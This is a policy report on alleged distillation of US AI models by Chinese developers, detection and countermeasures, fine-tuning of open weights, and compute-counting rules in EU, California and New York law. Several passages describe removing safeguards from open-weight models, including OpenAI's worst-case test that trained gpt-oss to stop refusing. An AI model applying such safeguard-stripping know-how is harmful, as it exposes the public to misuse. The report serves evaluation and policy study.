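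China's position has been less absolute in private. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

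### What the evidence supports

The accusers all have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports US controls on chip exports, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. The agencies belong to a government that wants to keep its lead over China. These interests don't make the claims false, but Anthropic's post contains no logs that an outsider could check.

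A provider's records can show that accounts connected to a company sent certain requests, but not that the company trained a model on the answers or how much the model improved. Some of the traffic may have had another purpose. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software, which could breach Anthropic's rules without contributing any training data. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model is better evidence of deliberate collection, although programmers also tend to move to a new model when it comes out.

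The advisory adds less independent confirmation than its official status suggests. It repeats the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch and cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, so it relies at least partly on the companies' own reports. The claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns is an inference, as SecureWorld points out. The agencies give no direct evidence of state direction.

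Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had definitely come out by January 2025. Claude 3.7 followed in February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The last three also came out after the period the agencies gave. OpenAI sold no models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", which probably refer to similarly named versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

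Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain much of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 at the end of the year. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and GPT-5 to V3.2. If the agencies meant whole families of models, the list is possible but the dates are still wrong. However, the advisory describes R1 as a model released in early 2025, and the list offers little support for the claim that the original R1 got its reasoning from American models. It doesn't even include o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. In 2025 the House committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to the same committee.

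The list of restricted capabilities that Moonshot allegedly extracted should not include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose permissive licence lets anyone train on its answers. The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5 is more plausible. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and US officials made their accusation about K3 in late July. Six weeks is too short to pre-train a large model but long enough for a late round of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic's second report also mentions one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models.

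The best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers' publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected o1 answers into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that Chinese developers have trained on American models' output, and that some did so openly, but the public still depends on the accusers for evidence of the alleged covert campaigns of millions of exchanges.

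### How much distillation contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution says large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach the frontier with far less compute.

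None of these measures how much the disputed data contributed. The closest to a numerical estimate is still Epoch AI's rough guess of a severalfold saving in compute. A proper measurement would require training the same model with and without the data, which only its developer could do.

The sizes of the campaigns don't settle the matter either. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, yet its 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of examples that greatly improved s1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could include a lot of repetition and ordinary programming.

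A slowdown in model releases after American companies block distillation would be informative, but other changes at the same time could also cause one. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, and Lin reports that new US limits on overseas computing could delay it further. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects measures against distillation to affect intermediate releases soonest, because those depend on later training, and the computing limits to affect large pre-training runs. If both kinds of release slow down, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from blocking distillation.

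### False alarms among millions of accounts

Even a very accurate detector can accuse many honest customers, because most customers are honest. Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 99% of those. The useful quantity is:

share of flagged accounts that are distillers = distillers flagged / (distillers flagged + honest accounts flagged)

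The detector flags 23,760 distillers. If it also flags 0.1% of the 9,976,000 honest accounts, it raises 9,976 false alarms, and about 70% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers. If it flags 1% of the honest accounts, the false alarms rise to 99,760 and the distillers' share falls to about 19%.

| Rate of false alarms | Distillers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Distillers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
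| 0.1% | 23,760 | 9,976 | 70% |
| 1% | 23,760 | 99,760 | 19% |
| 1%, followed by another check | 22,572 | 998 | 96% |

The last row assumes that the provider checks every flagged account again, using evidence unrelated to the original signal. This check confirms 95% of the flagged distillers and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged honest customers. The result is much better, although the check misses the other 5% of the flagged distillers.

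But real signals are usually related. A company whose software runs all day may have both suspicious volume and suspicious timing for the same innocent reason. Payment records and prompt content make a better pair because they are less likely to share an innocent cause. Judging a group of linked accounts together also helps, since coincidence is less likely to explain a pattern across hundreds of accounts than in one.

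The 10 million accounts and the error rates are hypothetical. Anthropic's post does not give the company's total number of accounts or its rate of false alarms. The post's figure of 24,000 counts only the accounts Anthropic found.

### Why providers pool their signals

A single company often sees only part of a campaign. Chinese developers reach American models through cloud companies and a grey market of resellers and proxies, which the agencies call "transfer stations". Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A model's owner may recognise the reseller without knowing its customers.

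Suppose a distiller sends 200,000 requests to each of five providers. Any one provider could mistake this for a large customer testing a product. If the providers compare records and find the same network addresses, similar payment details and activity at the same hours, that explanation becomes much less likely. Evidence from another company can therefore serve as the additional check in the example above. Anthropic says such evidence helped it identify some of the campaigns.

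The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and API resellers share information about network addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and authorities. The White House said in April that it would share information with AI companies and help them coordinate.

SecureWorld notes that competing companies still have no established way to share information on the scale the advisory describes. The agencies do not say who would convene the companies or what legal protection they would have. Sharing could also spread mistakes. If every provider acts on one company's false alarm, an honest customer could lose access to all of them.

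### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Identity checks make it harder to open fraudulent accounts in bulk. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says distillers exploited most often. Cheap and quick access also matters to these customers. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, and that their efforts against misuse have had mixed success.

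Providers can also withhold their models' reasoning, as OpenAI does. This keeps the full traces from student models, but honest customers lose a way to check how the model reached an answer. The protection is limited, since the student models in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment improved greatly without seeing their teacher's full reasoning.

The agencies' most contentious advice is to alter answers for suspected distillers without telling them. A provider might give shorter reasoning, reach the correct answer by a different path, vary the style or switch the account to a weaker model. The provider keeps the change secret because a distiller who knew of it could work around it. But The Next Web points out that ordinary customers flagged by mistake also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. With a 1% false-alarm rate in the example above, the provider would degrade the service for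 about four honest accounts for every distiller.

It is also uncertain how well altered answers would work. The s1 student improved sharply even though many of its teacher's answers were wrong, and small students can learn better from shorter reasoning or a weaker teacher. Those experiments used students with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the models trained by the companies in the advisory. The results still suggest that mild changes would protect less than the agencies hope, while stronger changes would do more harm to wrongly suspected customers.

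A provider can also use differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's output. More noise makes copying harder but can make the model less accurate. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest combining differential privacy with monitoring and limits on request rates.

Researchers who test models for safety could be flagged as distillers, because they send large numbers of similar prompts and often ask for reasoning. The agencies want providers to tell these researchers when a model's responses change, but a provider can do so only if it recognises them. If a provider gave unrecognised researchers a weaker model, they would underestimate what the real one can do, and so would a regulator that relies on their tests.

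### Purchased conversations

All of these defences act on the account that sends the requests, so they do little when a distiller buys transcripts of other people's conversations. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic's second report describes developers who bought users' transcripts from resellers.

Suppose a software company uses Claude for a year to fix bugs in its code, and somebody later sells the logs. The customer, its payments, its working hours and the variety of its tasks were all genuine. The provider's records contain no sign of distillation, because the requests were ordinary work when they were made and the sale took place outside the provider's systems. Better detectors would not help, and pooling records with other companies would only show more ordinary use.

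The logs may make good training data, since they contain real problems and often the user's corrections. A buyer can also reuse them to train one student model after another. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use one expensive query repeatedly.

A provider can forbid customers from selling its model's output and act against resellers that keep transcripts. It could also ask cloud companies and resellers to limit how long they store conversations. Proving that a particular student model learned from purchased transcripts would require evidence from the student itself, such as traces of a watermark or fingerprint in its output.

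### Law and sanctions

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters noted in November 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of model output to develop competing models, so the clearest violation is usually a breach of contract. A contract is hard to enforce against a company abroad that used false accounts, and a buyer of old logs may never have agreed to the terms.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounts to intellectual-property theft. In mid-November, two months after the advisory, Reuters still described this only as a warning. Chinese developers had meanwhile asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

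The binding measure that followed was a Commerce Department rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies with headquarters in China. According to Lin, some operators that already provide such services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The training step in distillation takes so little computing power that a developer with a strong base model and a collection of answers could continue distilling with the hardware it has, although Anthropic argues that limits on chips also limit distillation.

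## Fine-tuning and further training of existing weights

A developer who holds a model's weights can improve the model on chips the developer owns or rents, so no model provider can suspend an account or search its logs for suspicious requests. The weights may come from an open release, a theft or the developer's own earlier work. Many improvements take too little new computation for a monitor of training compute to notice.

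### What a holder of the weights can add

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers written by people or, in distillation, by a teacher model. It usually needs little data, and the earlier example with 10 billion tokens fell below even the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

Reinforcement learning tends to take more compute, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took roughly 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

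Continued pre-training gives the model more text to predict, either general or from one field. The usual formula applies. Another trillion tokens would take the 70-billion-parameter model:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40% of rated speed, 2,000 H100s would finish this in about six days. Sixteen would need about two years.

Model expansion starts a larger model from a smaller one's weights instead of training it from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute. Expanding a smaller model into the 70-billion-parameter one would therefore take between 1.5 and 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24, which is still a large run on thousands of chips.

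Giving a model tools requires little or no training. A developer can connect the model to a web browser or a programming environment and write software that organises its work. The developer can also let the model reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal run-time compute can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Every answer requires this extra run-time compute, so the approach is more practical for someone who needs a few very good answers than for a company serving millions of people.

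In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

| Addition | Example | New training compute | Would a monitor of large training runs see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70-billion-parameter model, 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | No |
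| Reinforcement learning | R1-Zero | About 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Only under the draft treaty |
| Continued pre-training | 70-billion-parameter model, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Only under the draft treaty |
| Model expansion | A smaller model grown to 70 billion parameters | 1.5 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Only under the draft treaty |
| Tools | Web browsing, software for agents | None, or a small fine-tuning run | No |
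| Longer reasoning | More computation per answer | None | No |

None of these additions would reach the EU's or California's threshold by itself.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements of such different kinds are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement:

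compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute a model without the improvement would need to match the improved one. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP from 50% to 60% on some test. If a model without fine-tuning would need 10^25 FLOP to score 60%, the gain (C′/C) is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from fourteen published techniques. They ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a minimum. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.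 The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of Toolformer's pre-training compute.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gains applied to particular tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, and then on human preferences, gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. A regulator therefore can't account for fine-tuning by multiplying a model's training compute by a single gain.

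Compute-equivalent gain is even less reliable as a measure for reasoning models. Epoch AI argues that if OpenAI had spent o1's extra training compute on more pre-training for GPT-4o, the scores would barely have changed. For hard mathematics, matching the improvement might take a pre-training run too large for anyone to carry out, in which case the compute-equivalent gain would be a guess.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

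In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, a rate of at least 250-fold a year, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Such fast growth could continue only while reasoning training was a small part of total training compute. If it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, a single tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that a developer can expand it only about as fast as the whole computing budget. The largest reinforcement learning runs should therefore become easier for compute monitors to detect.

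Smaller runs can still add a great deal of capability. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps.

More recent evidence comes from developers who kept training the same family of models. In May 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of these models' training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

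| Model | Release | Training compute | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148.2 |

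From V3 to V3.2, DeepSeek's total training compute rose by 27% and its score rose by 13 points. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart. V3.2 scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 120 times as much as V3.2. All six models in the table are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even counting every stage of training.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this improvement. The later models also reason for longer before answering, and their developers had better data, possibly including answers from American models. Epoch AI's totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Still, the table shows that a developer can improve a base model greatly without reaching the EU's threshold.

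Further training does not always have such large effects. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning adds only about 2% to general performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. The size of the effect depends largely on what the model has already learned and what the new training rewards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

When OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight model in 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test. Earlier open releases had usually come with figures on how often the model refused harmful requests, but those figures are little help in judging a model whose weights an attacker has changed.

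OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. They made one version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and trained others further in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

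At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about seven times as much. An attacker who spent a million dollars on further training would exceed the draft treaty's limit but stay far below the thresholds in current law.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model with "High" capability could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

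In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. It generally beat the other open models, though often narrowly, and was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

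In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and the model remained behind o3. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge and happened because the model managed its time badly, used tools incorrectly or gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and further training in cybersecurity did not fix these weaknesses.

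OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field even after this training. OpenAI then released the weights in August 2025.

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, but it tested the model more strictly than is usual. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try additional pre-training to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker with better data might get further. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little to the last.

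The gpt-oss result probably differs from R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics because R1-Zero started from a base model with no reinforcement learning, while gpt-oss had already had a lot. The first large round of such training probably brings out much more capability than a second one.

### Tests since then

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open release. Government institutes' tests in 2026 have been less demanding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, but CAISI did not test a version without them. The UK's AI Security Institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested in July 2026. Its report, *How Far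 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, says the scores are therefore probably slightly too low.

UK AISI and CAISI began their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before Moonshot released the model's weights. TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. These assessments are useful as a minimum estimate, since they do not measure what a well-funded attacker could add.

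### Why the starting point matters most

As with distillation, the base model largely determines how much further training can achieve. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought R1-Zero to 71% on AIME and a much smaller Qwen model to 47%. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques work only when the model is large enough.

An attacker's starting point can improve quickly as developers release stronger open-weight models. In August 2025, an attacker could have downloaded gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. By waiting until April 2026, the attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, and gained about 11 points without any training. K2.6 also scores higher than o3, the closed model that OpenAI's altered gpt-oss mostly failed to match. The index measures general ability, so these scores don't prove that K2.6 is better at any particular dangerous task.

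A limit on further training therefore does little to restrict what a holder of very strong weights can do with them. The quality of the best available weights matters more.

### How far open weights trail closed models

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best models by about four months is an average over the days from January to late May 2026. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test was generous to the open model, which only had to come out ahead in 5% of simulated comparisons. When the researchers required it to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

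Both figures may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize for the public ones. Closed developers also leave some of their best models unreleased.

The estimate depends heavily on the test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time, and several groups compared it with older closed models. The most favourable comparison is in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project that uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

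| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI combines its two results into a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The longer of the two lags comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag on its own cyber index at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The two organisations use different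 tests, so Epoch's higher estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

These lags were also measured against past closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will match them as quickly. In CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on browser software, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

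AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A thief who steals a closed model's weights removes that time altogether.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

Weights are files, so once other people have copies, those copies keep working even if the developer deletes its own and stops offering the model. Because the copies don't need the developer's servers, the developer cannot switch them off, patch them or see who is using them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that misuse can begin almost immediately after release, long before anyone has finished studying the model.

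Safeguards in the weights do not solve this. Anyone who holds the weights can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and AISI notes that this is often easy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that current protections typically fail against the range of changes a holder can make.

Theft of model weights has the same result as public release, although fewer people may have the file at first. Police could seize a thief's computers, but they would struggle to prove that no copy remained elsewhere. The thief also has good reason to keep quiet, whereas regulators at least know which model is in circulation after a public release.

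### What remains observable

The first record of a project that builds on existing weights is the download. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, ranks models by how often people download them, but these figures are a poor measure of risk. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. Download counts also don't measure later copying or use. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face before testing its ability to attack software.

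The Combating Terrorism Center notes that people can run an open-weight model on their own machines or use a company that runs it for them. Such a company could record requests and block some of them, and customers without enough chips may have little choice but to use one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at four bits each take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of sixteen standard H100s. Under the draft treaty, a cluster that could hold the whole model in its chips' memory would have to be registered. Smaller models avoid this constraint, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year of their release.

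Cloud companies can notice further training on chips they rent out because they know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers, and a developer fine-tuning the same model could look much the same in billing records alone. Large continued pre-training runs are easier to notice because they occupy many chips for days or weeks.

Published derivatives are the easiest to study. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Hugging Face holds thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. A regulator can download and test these, which gives a rough idea of what ordinary users can do. But the people who publish their models are not trying to hide them. If a developer releases a derivative without naming its parent, investigators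 have to establish the connection by comparing the models. If the developer never releases it, they may have nothing to compare.

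## How rules count the compute behind a derivative model

Even when a developer discloses which models it used to make a derivative, a regulator has to decide how much of those models' computation to count toward the derivative's total. Suppose a small company downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples and fine-tunes it on a closed model's answers. Five pieces of computation went into the result.

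| Computation | Who did it | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | Another company, which released the weights | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | The closed model's owner | 2 × 10^26 |
| Generating 20 billion tokens of answers, half of which the small company discards | The closed model's owner, for a fee | 2 × 10^22 |
| Five abandoned trial runs | The small company | 2.1 × 10^22 |
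| Final fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | The small company | 4.2 × 10^21 |

The teacher is hypothetical. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher that uses 500 billion parameters needs:

2 × (500 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

The same student model can fall below every threshold in EU law, California law and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, or above all of them, depending on which compute a rule counts. Its total is 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP if the rule counts only the final run and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50,000 times as much, if it counts everything.

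### What the European Commission counts

The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what that includes. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, and it has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. However, the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

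Developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. A developer who starts from existing weights has to add the compute used to create them. The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts if the public has no access to the data, including compute used for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

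The Commission doesn't count the compute used for training a teacher model, for safety testing, for models that only supply rewards during reinforcement learning, or for experiments that only informed the researchers. The small company's student model therefore has a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost all of it from the base model. If the teacher's training counted too, the total would be about 20 times the EU's threshold.

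Synthetic data that anyone can access is also exempt, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Generating ten trillion tokens with the same teacher would take 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU's threshold. A developer training on those tokens has to count all of that compute if it keeps them private, but can leave it out if it publishes them.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken 1.04 × 10^25, so a reported total just below the threshold is weak evidence that the model is actually under it.

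### The one-third test

Someone who modifies another company's model does not automatically take on a provider's legal duties. According to the European Commission, that happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training:

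modification compute > original training compute / 3

The threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the small company's final run uses 0.2% of that. The company therefore does not become a provider, and the run does not require anyone to prepare new documents or a new risk assessment for the student model.

The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would therefore be stricter for those who modify large models.

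If modifiers do not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, their threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. This usually makes the test stricter. Without a figure for the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute, the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document the changes and the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models.

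One-third is a high threshold. The reinforcement learning that gave R1-Zero its large gain in mathematics used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. An outsider who did the same to someone else's open weights would fall below the threshold. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge also reports fine-tuning projects that quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

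Several companies can also modify a model in turn. If four each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total almost triples, but none of them adds a third. The Commission admits that few current modifications meet its test, which it designed mainly for the future. It also calls the test indicative, so it could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

A provider cannot restart the compute count on its own model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the large pre-training run, including distillation and merging weights, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

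Scher and colleagues' draft treaty instead applies its fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP to further training, regardless of how much compute the original model took to train. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this limit is 21 times lower than the one-third threshold, and it can be applied even if nobody knows the original compute. The small company's run would still use only about 4% of the allowance.

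### American laws and New York's deleted clause

Early American measures, such as Executive Order 14110, gave regulators a compute threshold but little guidance on how to count compute toward it. A 2025 US export rule used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to control exports of model weights (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*). The US government has since dropped both the order and the export rule.

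The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is more specific. It counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. A developer therefore cannot stay below 10^26 operations by splitting the training into stages. But the definition doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data, so it is open to dispute whether the compute used to generate a teacher's answers counts.

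New York's law originally covered distillation explicitly. The New York State Senate's 2025 bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also applied to any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier version of the bill set no minimum cost for distilled models.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's frontier AI law in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027 and bring it into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 article, which contained the distillation clause, and replaces it with one that does not mention distillation. A distilled model will then count as a frontier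 model in New York only if its own total compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

The old clause defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model trains a smaller one with similar capabilities. This would not clearly cover a student as large as its teacher, or one trained through reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades. The bill also applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, so most outsiders distilling a frontier model would have been exempt. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own flagships.

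The new law's threshold also depends on how much compute the developer itself used. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. Someone who downloads a model above that threshold and fine-tunes it with little compute does not become a frontier developer.

### Seven principles for a fuller count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier want rules that leave developers less room to understate the compute behind a model. They propose seven principles, which would affect derivative models in different ways, but no threshold of their own.

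| Principle | Effect on a derivative model |
|---|---|
| Count all of a project's costs and compute | Includes a teacher that the developer trained, and abandoned versions |
| Exclude open resources from others | Leaves out a downloaded base model |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Leaves out training a model to refuse criminal requests, if it adds no capability |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Lets a developer estimate the compute behind purchased answers |
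| Require itemised reports | Shows an auditor each estimate and exemption |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Can catch a project that is small on one measure but large on the other |
| Update the rules regularly | Allows for new training methods |

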